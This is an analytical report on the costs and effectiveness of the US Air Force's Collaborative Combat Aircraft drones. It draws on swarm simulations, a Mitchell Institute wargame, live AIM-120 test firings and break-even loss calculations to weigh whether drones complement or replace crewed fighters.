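*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) uses computer simulations to study how the number of drones trades off against their weapons. In one scenario, a swarm of attacking drones flies towards a valuable target and a defending swarm comes out to stop it. Each drone shoots at the nearest enemy and is less likely to succeed at longer distances. The attackers also steer around the defenders.

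Avoidance alone can decide a battle. In a sample run with 40 identical drones on each side, the attackers destroyed every defender and then the target. The defenders had flown straight at the swarm and ended up chasing it from behind.

When the researchers varied the numbers and weapons, the size of the defending swarm at which the battle turned in its favour followed a simple rule:

turning point = A × number of attackers × (attackers' rate of fire ÷ defenders' rate of fire)^0.6

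The exponent is between 0.5, the value under Lanchester's square law, and 1, the value for duels, and is closer to 0.5. Doubling the defenders' rate of fire reduces the number needed by about a third, while doubling their numbers offsets twice as many attackers. Buying more drones is therefore more effective than buying faster-firing ones, if the two improvements cost the same.

The factor A depends on r, the defenders' weapon range divided by the attackers'. When r is at least 0.6, A is about 5e^(−1.8r). Cutting r from 1 to 0.6 doubles the number of defenders needed.

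When the range of the defenders' weapons falls below a critical value, the requirement rises abruptly, as if the attacking swarm were 10 to 100 times as large. Clark and colleagues think this threshold is related to the distance at which the attackers turn away. Defenders with very short-ranged weapons rarely get a shot at an enemy that keeps its distance, so adding more of them helps very little.

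A planner can use the formula to compare prices. In the paper's example, the planner faces 50 attackers and can choose between a drone that fires twice as fast as the attackers but has two thirds of their range, and one that matches them in both. Reliable success takes about twice as many drones as the turning point, which means 99 of the fast-firing drones or 83 of the longer-ranged ones. The longer-ranged drone is therefore the better buy if it costs up to about 20 percent more.

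These numbers come from an invented battle, with only five runs averaged for each setting, and the researchers note that checking the model against real drones is a separate task. But the threshold points to a possible weakness of the CCA. The Mitchell Institute's analysts say that China's most advanced fighters can already fire missiles that outrange the AIM-120, the missile both CCA designs have fired in tests. If that lets Chinese pilots stay out of reach, buying more drones won't solve the problem unless they have a longer-range missile or enough stealth to get close.

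### The Mitchell Institute's wargame

*The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) describes a wargame that the Mitchell Institute held in July 2023 about a Chinese attack on Taiwan in 2030. The paper provides the most detailed public evidence on which drones military planners would choose.

Three teams of Air Force and industry experts played the American side. One had to clear Chinese fighters and radar aircraft from the path of an attack, another to protect American tankers and radar aircraft, and the third to suppress the air defences of Chinese warships. An opposing team fired missiles at American air bases. Besides fighters and Reapers, the American teams could choose from ten imaginary CCAs in three price bands: $2–15 million, $15–40 million, and above $40 million.

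For the first two days, the teams asked for 562 drones, 402 of them a single cheap model. It was about the size of a cruise missile, flew below the speed of sound and carried two air-to-air missiles. It had no landing gear, so crews launched it from bombers, from F-15EX fighters or from the ground by rocket, and didn't expect to recover it.

The teams chose it because they expected severe losses against air defences that were still intact. They used cheap drones to make Chinese radars switch on and reveal their positions, and to draw missiles away from crewed aircraft. A Chinese commander couldn't tell which drones were armed, so would have to treat them all as threats. Launching the drones from small, scattered sites also made them harder to destroy on the ground.

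At $2–15 million each, the 402 drones would cost between $0.8 billion and $6 billion. Arming each drone with two $1 million missiles would add another $0.8 billion, as much as the drones themselves would cost at the lowest price.

For the following two weeks, the teams asked for 432 drones and shifted towards mid-priced reusable models, some of which carried six missiles. In Hamilton's model for RAND, such a switch saved almost nothing, but the teams had other reasons for it, including wanting more weapons and sensors in the battle.

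No team chose either of the two most expensive designs, which could fly faster than sound and turn hard like fighters. The teams reasoned that at those prices the Air Force would do better to buy more F-35As.

The experts' preferences are only indirect evidence about cost per effect. The report's findings come from what the teams chose to use, so a planner can't use them to work out how many targets a drone would destroy per sortie in a real war. The prices were also rough estimates from an earlier workshop.

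The players' interests could also have influenced the result. Defense One's *Robot wingmen vs. China* notes that defence companies sponsor the Mitchell Institute. One participant, Robert Winkler of Kratos, which sells cheap drones, said affordability was the biggest lesson and that his team tended to use drones costing around $10 million. But the Air Force's own wargames also favoured large numbers of simple aircraft, so the players' interests are less likely to explain the whole result.

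The game's drones were also better than the real ones in important ways. The reusable model that flew with the fighters carried six missiles and had a range of 3,000 nautical miles. The real CCAs have a combat radius of 700 miles, which suggests a range of about 1,400, since combat radius is roughly half of range. The cheap model that dominated the first two days has no equivalent in the Air Force's first batch, which are all reusable aircraft that take off from runways. The game is therefore stronger evidence for buying a mixture of drones than for buying the FQ-42 and FQ-44.

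Gunzinger told Defense One that the Air Force would need to buy thousands of drones, since the teams wanted hundreds on the first day. For the first two days, they requested more than the 500 CCAs that the service hopes to have by 2032.

### Live missile tests

In July 2026, a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target" that existed only in software (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*). The missile was inert (Air Force Times, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). In November, a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay over the Navy's China Lake range (D'Urso, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, 2026).

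Before these shots, the Air Force flew the drones with inert weapons to check how the aircraft handled, then tested the data link between aircraft and missile in simulated firings. The live shots showed that the missile separates safely and that the aircraft carries out an operator's command to fire.

Other countries have also fired missiles from similar drones. Turkey's Kizilelma shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile in late 2025, and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 soon afterwards. Rogoway mentions both tests but considers the YFQ-42A the first aircraft of this kind to fire a missile from an internal bay.

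None of these tests gives a value for E. A digital target can't jam a radar, turn away or shoot back, and a single launch doesn't establish how often a drone would hit. Even ten hits in ten shots would only show, at the 95 percent confidence level, that the true hit rate was above 74 percent under the same conditions. The Air Force also has little experience of using the drones with fighters. In September 2026 they were flying alongside crewed aircraft, but full trials of the two working as a team had not yet taken place (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*).

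Human control could also reduce what a drone achieves in wartime. The Air Force says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator makes every decision to fire. If an enemy jams the link to the operator before that decision reaches the drone, the drone can't shoot. Suppose a drone does half a fighter's work when its link works, but jamming prevents it from firing on 30 percent of sorties. It then does 35 percent of the fighter's work on average, and its break-even loss rate falls from 7.7 to 5.3 percent.

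Players in the Mitchell wargame disagreed about how serious this problem would be. Some thought short-range radio links of about 50 miles, which are hard to jam, would be enough if one or two aircraft in each group carried longer-range equipment. Others wanted drones to be able to attack without a human's approval in some circumstances. One team planned for a person to review each drone's sensor data and then clear it to attack, and debated when to let it continue alone.

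### Complement or substitute

The Air Force presents the CCA as a partner that extends crewed fighters' "reach, awareness and survivability", according to *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026). If it does, the cost comparison should cover the whole formation. In the Mitchell wargame, one team sent out four F-22s with eight drones and eight F-35s with 16, or two drones per fighter.

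A drone that looks too expensive when judged alone can be worthwhile in such a formation. Suppose each drone does half a fighter's work and the enemy destroys it on 10 percent of sorties, which is above its break-even rate of 7.7 percent. Suppose also that the drones fly ahead and draw the enemy's fire, which cuts the fighter's loss rate from 5 to 2 percent.

| | Cost per sortie | Work done (one fighter = 1) | Cost per unit of work |
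|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter alone | $4.7 million | 1 | $4.7 million |
| Two drones alone | $6.1 million | 1 | $6.1 million |
| One fighter with two drones | $8.1 million | 2 | $4.05 million |

Adding drones to the fighter saves $2.7 million in fighter losses per sortie, which makes the formation the cheapest option even though drones alone are the most expensive. The drones would be worth adding as long as they reduced the fighter's loss rate to 3.4 percent or less. Nobody has measured such a reduction, but it is plausible, because drones that search with their own radars and fire their own missiles allow a stealthy fighter to keep its radar off and its weapons bay closed, both of which make it harder to find.

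All the experts in the wargame agreed that drones would not reduce the number of modern fighters the Air Force needs. The service is already short of them. Mitchell Institute's *Logistics While Under Attack* (2025) counts only 120 F-22s assigned to combat units, and argues that these and the F-35s can't fly enough sorties to defeat China and meet the Air Force's other commitments. Drones would therefore fill that shortage rather than replace fighters.

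The argument that drones can replace fighters starts with the missions that drones could take over completely. The same experts sent cheap drones, instead of fighters, into the most dangerous airspace on the first days of the war. They also rejected the most expensive drones because an F-35A would be a better use of the money, so they were treating drones and fighters as alternatives. These choices are hard to reconcile with their claim that drones are purely an addition, unless that claim is only about the total number of fighters and not about each mission.

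Gunzinger and colleagues also warn against using drones only to assist crewed aircraft. They compare this to how France used tanks before the Second World War, mainly to support infantry, while Germany massed its tanks to lead attacks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*, they want drones that operate independently and aren't merely "tethered" to crewed aircraft.

But independent drones, which fight as the main force, cost more than drones that follow a fighter because they need better autonomy and sensors. The most expensive drones in the wargame cost so much that nobody wanted them. Players disagreed about how much of the extra cost would come from autonomy. Some argued that testing the software is the main expense and that copying it to more aircraft costs little. If so, a large fleet would make independent drones more affordable, though each would still need its own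 sensors.

Major General Joseph Kunkel, who described the CCA as a missile truck, thought the drones would be worth having even if they weren't cheap, because commanders could "take risks we wouldn't take with something that has a person in it". This is a reason to use drones instead of crewed fighters on the most dangerous missions, but it is little help in judging whether the Air Force could manage with fewer fighters overall.

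The two views lead to different budgets. If drones replace fighters, the Air Force can buy three $30 million drones for each $90 million fighter it gives up. If it keeps every fighter it planned, a fleet of 500 drones adds $15 billion to its aircraft spending. To recover that sum through avoided fighter losses alone, the drones would have to save 167 fighters, not counting the drones lost or the targets they hit.
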